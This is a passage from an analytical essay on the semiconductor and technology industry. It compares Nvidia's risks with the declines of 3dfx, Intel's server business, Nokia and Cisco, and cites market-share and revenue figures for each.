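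The size of 3dfx's lead depends on what counts as the market. GameSpot's *3Dfx's Reasons to Boast* reports that it took 87% of US retail revenue from 3D-only cards in 1997, while a count cited by its rival NEC gave it 26%. Most PCs had cheaper 3D chips, and 3dfx sold few of those. Figures in *Intel Stakes 3D Claim, But ATI Takes Lead* (Glaskowsky, 1999) put 3dfx at 7% of all 3D chips sold for PCs in 1998 and Nvidia at 9%. In 1999 the market grew about 13%, to 81 million chips. Figures in *PC 3D Prepares for PlayStation* (Glaskowsky, 2000) show that 3dfx's share fell to 4% that year and Nvidia's rose to 20%.

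The 3dfx figures below come from 3dfx Interactive's *Form 10-K* (2001). The Nvidia figures come from the company history *NVIDIA Corporation* and Gamasutra's *Nvidia Doubled Revenues, Profits Last Year*.

| Financial year | 3dfx revenue | 3dfx net result | Nvidia revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 (Nvidia: to January 1999) | $203 million | $22 million profit | $158 million |
| To January 2000 | $361 million | $63 million loss | about $375 million |
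| To January 2001 | $233 million | $341 million loss | $735 million |

3dfx's revenue rose 78% from 1998 to 1999, even though it sold 37% fewer chips. Revenue probably rose mainly because 3dfx had started selling whole graphics cards, which cost much more than the chips on them.

Nvidia beat 3dfx mainly by releasing chips faster. According to Salon's *The prince of polygons* (2002), graphics companies took eight months to two years over each product until Nvidia began releasing a new or improved one every six months. 3dfx's Voodoo 3 came out five months late in 1999. Glaskowsky estimates that 3D chips became about four times as fast that year. At that rate, a chip five months late faces rivals about 1.8 times as fast as its designers expected.

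Nvidia kept to its schedule by holding unfinished features back for the next release. A layer of software between games and the chip also helped, as described in *The Dawn Of Nvidia's Technology* (DSHR's Blog, 2025), by an early Nvidia engineer. Programs requested an operation the same way whether the chip or Nvidia's software carried it out, so if a circuit didn't work, Nvidia could do the job in software, more slowly, and still ship the chip on time.

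Glide protected 3dfx at first, and was largely why the Voodoo 2 stayed barely ahead of Nvidia's 1998 chip, according to TechSpot's *History of the GPU*. But Microsoft was improving Direct3D, an interface that let one version of a game run on any company's chip. According to Peddie's *Famous Graphics Chips 3Dfx’s Voodoo*, supporting Glide as well cost developers extra, so 3dfx found it harder to get leading games. The card maker Creative wrote software that let Glide games run on its Nvidia-based cards, and 3dfx sued.

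Nvidia had nearly made a similar mistake. Its first chip drew curved surfaces, while Direct3D used triangles, and according to DSHR's Blog, the company struggled to give up its own method. Nvidia was close to bankruptcy by the time it shipped its first successful triangle-based chip in 1997.

3dfx then lost many of the companies that had bought its chips. In December 1998 it agreed to buy the card maker STB for $141 million in shares and stopped selling its newest chips to other card makers, many of which turned to Nvidia. In June 2000 3dfx announced that one of its cards had been the best seller in US shops for 12 months in a row (3dfx Interactive, 2000). Six months later it agreed to sell its main assets to Nvidia for $70 million in cash and up to a million Nvidia shares. Shops accounted for only about a tenth of the 3D card market, according to an estimate in Salon, and 3dfx had never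 done well with the PC makers that bought most of the rest.

3dfx fell mostly because of its own decisions, which Direct3D made more damaging. No customer replaced 3dfx's chips with chips it had designed itself. One company owns CUDA, as 3dfx owned Glide, and PyTorch now plays part of Direct3D's role. However, Microsoft controlled the operating system on which nearly all PC games ran, and nobody has that kind of control over AI software. Nvidia also releases chips much more reliably than 3dfx did, although Google's plan to release a new TPU every six months could put the kind of pressure on Nvidia that Nvidia once put on 3dfx.

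### Intel's server processors

Intel sold about 99% of x86 server processors in 2017, the year AMD returned to the market with its EPYC line. Intel had already won back share from AMD once, after AMD reached 26.2% in 2006, according to CRN's *AMD Nears A Quarter Of x86 CPU Market Share*.

This time Intel had trouble in its factories. It had planned to move to its 10-nanometre manufacturing process around 2016, but it didn't release mainstream server processors made with that process until April 2021. Intel had designed its new processors for that process, so the delay held them up too. AMD had given up its own factories and could use TSMC's. In August 2019 AMD released a server processor with 64 cores, when Intel's mainstream ones had at most 28.

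The table shows AMD's share of x86 server processors sold each fourth quarter, as counted by Mercury Research, and the full-year revenue of Intel's data-centre division. Intel changed the makeup of the division in 2022, so the last revenue figure is not exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Year | AMD's share | Intel's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1% | $19.1 billion |
| 2020 | 7% | $26.1 billion |
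| 2023 | 23% | $15.5 billion |

Intel's revenue grew by more than a third in the first three years, which made the problem easy to miss, but then it dropped sharply.

AMD's share of server x86 CPU shipments rose to 33.2% in the first quarter of 2026 from 27.2% a year earlier, while Intel's shipments were roughly flat, HotHardware reports. These figures imply that the market grew about 9% and AMD's shipments grew by about a third. AMD also took 46.2% of the revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*, so its average server chip sold for about 1.7 times as much as Intel's.

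Intel's revenue has since recovered, though the company is still losing market share. Its data-centre revenue grew by a record 59% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, thanks to spending on AI. In the same quarter, its combined share of x86 processors for PCs and servers fell below 70% for the first time since 1995, according to CRN's *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*.

The x86 figures understate Intel's loss because they leave out processors based on designs from the British company Arm. Amazon's Graviton is the best known, but Google and Microsoft have similar chips, and Nvidia's AI racks also use Arm processors. Shipments of Arm server processors nearly doubled, according to TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record*, a report on early 2026. If Arm processors made up a quarter of all server processors, Intel's 67% of the x86 market would be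 about 50% of the total.

Intel's own failure made the chips its customers designed more attractive. When Intel improved, those customers had no need to go back because they had already paid for design teams and moved their software. The same could happen to Nvidia if one bad generation of its chips pushed Microsoft or Meta into using their own on a large scale.

A manufacturing delay like Intel's is less of a threat to Nvidia, since TSMC also makes most of its rivals' chips and a problem there would delay them too. AMD had an easier task against Intel than it has against Nvidia, because its processors ran nearly all of Intel's software unchanged and were often better. It still took seven years to reach about a quarter of the market, because companies test new servers cautiously and AMD couldn't always supply enough in the early years. AI chips require more software work, but buyers add new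 capacity much faster, so a good rival today would probably need less than seven years to gain a similar share.

### Nokia

Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone. The table uses Gartner's count for 2007 and IDC's for later years.

| Year | All smartphones | Nokia's smartphones | Nokia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 122 million | 60 million | 49% |
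| 2009 | 174 million | 68 million | 39% |
| 2010 | 303 million | 100 million | 33% |
| 2011 | 495 million | 77 million | 16% |
| 2012 | 713 million | 35 million | 5% |

Nokia sold two-thirds more smartphones in 2010 than in 2007, though many were cheap and its share of the smartphone market had fallen by a third. Revenue from all its phones, including basic ones, fell from €37.7 billion to €29.1 billion over those years, so the decline appeared in revenue before it appeared in unit sales. Smartphone revenue then fell from €14.9 billion in 2010 to €5.4 billion in 2012.

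Nokia's smartphones ran Symbian, an operating system designed when phones had keypads and very little memory. The iPhone was built around a touchscreen, and from 2008 Apple let outside developers sell apps for it through a single store. Google gave its Android system to any phone maker for free. Samsung and others could therefore match most of the iPhone's features without writing an operating system, and developers could reach all of these companies' customers with one app. Symbian had several incompatible versions and was hard to write apps for.

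Nokia was slow to replace its Symbian operating system and then handled the switch badly. In February 2011 it announced that it would move to Microsoft's Windows Phone, but its first Windows phones arrived only in November, so for nine months it was selling phones with a system it had publicly said it would replace. In 2013 it agreed to sell the phone business to Microsoft.

Nokia fell because the technology changed, and its response made the fall worse. Its customers could not have made their own phones. Nvidia would be in a similar position if AI moved to a kind of computing that GPUs did badly, or if free software made every chip equally easy to use. The second seems closer to happening, because AI agents can already move some models to other chips within days. But Nvidia has adapted much earlier than Nokia did, adding tensor cores and licensing Groq's technology before its sales suffered.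 The main lesson for Nvidia is that unit sales can keep growing rapidly until about a year before a collapse.

### Cisco

Cisco sells routers and switches, the machines that direct data through networks. Its annual sales grew from $70 million in 1990 to $18.9 billion in 2000 as companies connected to the internet. It then kept a large share of the market for more than two decades, but that share shrank. According to IDC, Cisco's share of revenue from Ethernet switches, the most common type, fell from about 60% in 2013 to a little over 40% in 2022.

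The market grew from about $22 billion to about $37 billion over those nine years, so Cisco's switch revenue still rose by roughly a fifth. Its total revenue went from $48.6 billion in its 2013 financial year to $57.0 billion in 2023, helped by acquisitions and software. Its gross margin stayed at about 60% or more.

Cisco lost much more market share in data centres. The research firm Crehan estimated that Cisco's share of fast data-centre switches fell from more than three-quarters in 2012 to about half by 2018. Traditional switches had many features for offices and telephone companies, but hyperscalers needed few of them. They wanted very large numbers of simple, fast switches that their own software could control.

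Google began building its own switches in the mid-2000s, and Facebook presented its own design in 2014. Both companies used chips that Broadcom sold to any buyer and hired Asian manufacturers to assemble the switches. Arista, founded in 2004, sold finished switches based on similar chips, with software that suited large data centres. Its revenue grew from about $0.2 billion in 2012 to $7.0 billion in 2024, when Microsoft and Meta provided about a third of it.

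Part of Cisco's loss came from customers making their own products, and much of the rest came from a change in what data centres needed. Cisco also responded slowly, perhaps because cheap switches would have competed with its own expensive ones. It began selling its chips separately only in 2019. It has since recovered some of the lost business, and in its 2025 financial year it took more than $2 billion of AI-related orders from hyperscalers.

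Most of Cisco's other customers stayed. A bank or a hospital had no reason to design a switch, and its engineers had often trained for years on Cisco's equipment. Nvidia has a similar base of smaller customers who use its CUDA software.

### What would be different for Nvidia

Nvidia has the same kind of customers as Cisco did, and they can turn to the same supplier, Broadcom, which now helps Google and OpenAI build their AI chips. Hyperscalers were a small part of Cisco's business when they began to leave, but they provide more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia's customers should need longer to leave, though, because a GPU is harder to replace than a switch, which does a simpler job and follows published standards.

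Fast market growth would make a loss of share much harder to see in Nvidia's accounts than it was in Cisco's. If a company's share falls from 60% to 43%, the market must grow by 40% to keep the company's revenue constant. That takes about six years at the growth rate of Cisco's switch market, but only about six months in a market that doubles every year. Nvidia's revenue could keep reaching new highs while its share fell quickly, as Intel's did before 2021.

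Cisco's worst crisis came in early 2001, when its sales fell 30% in a single quarter. This happened mainly because telephone and internet companies had run out of money, and had little to do with market share. Cisco had ordered parts for growth that never came and took a charge of about $2.2 billion for excess stock. It had also lent customers money to buy its equipment. Nvidia's supply commitments and customer guarantees expose it to the same risk, even if no rival gains share.
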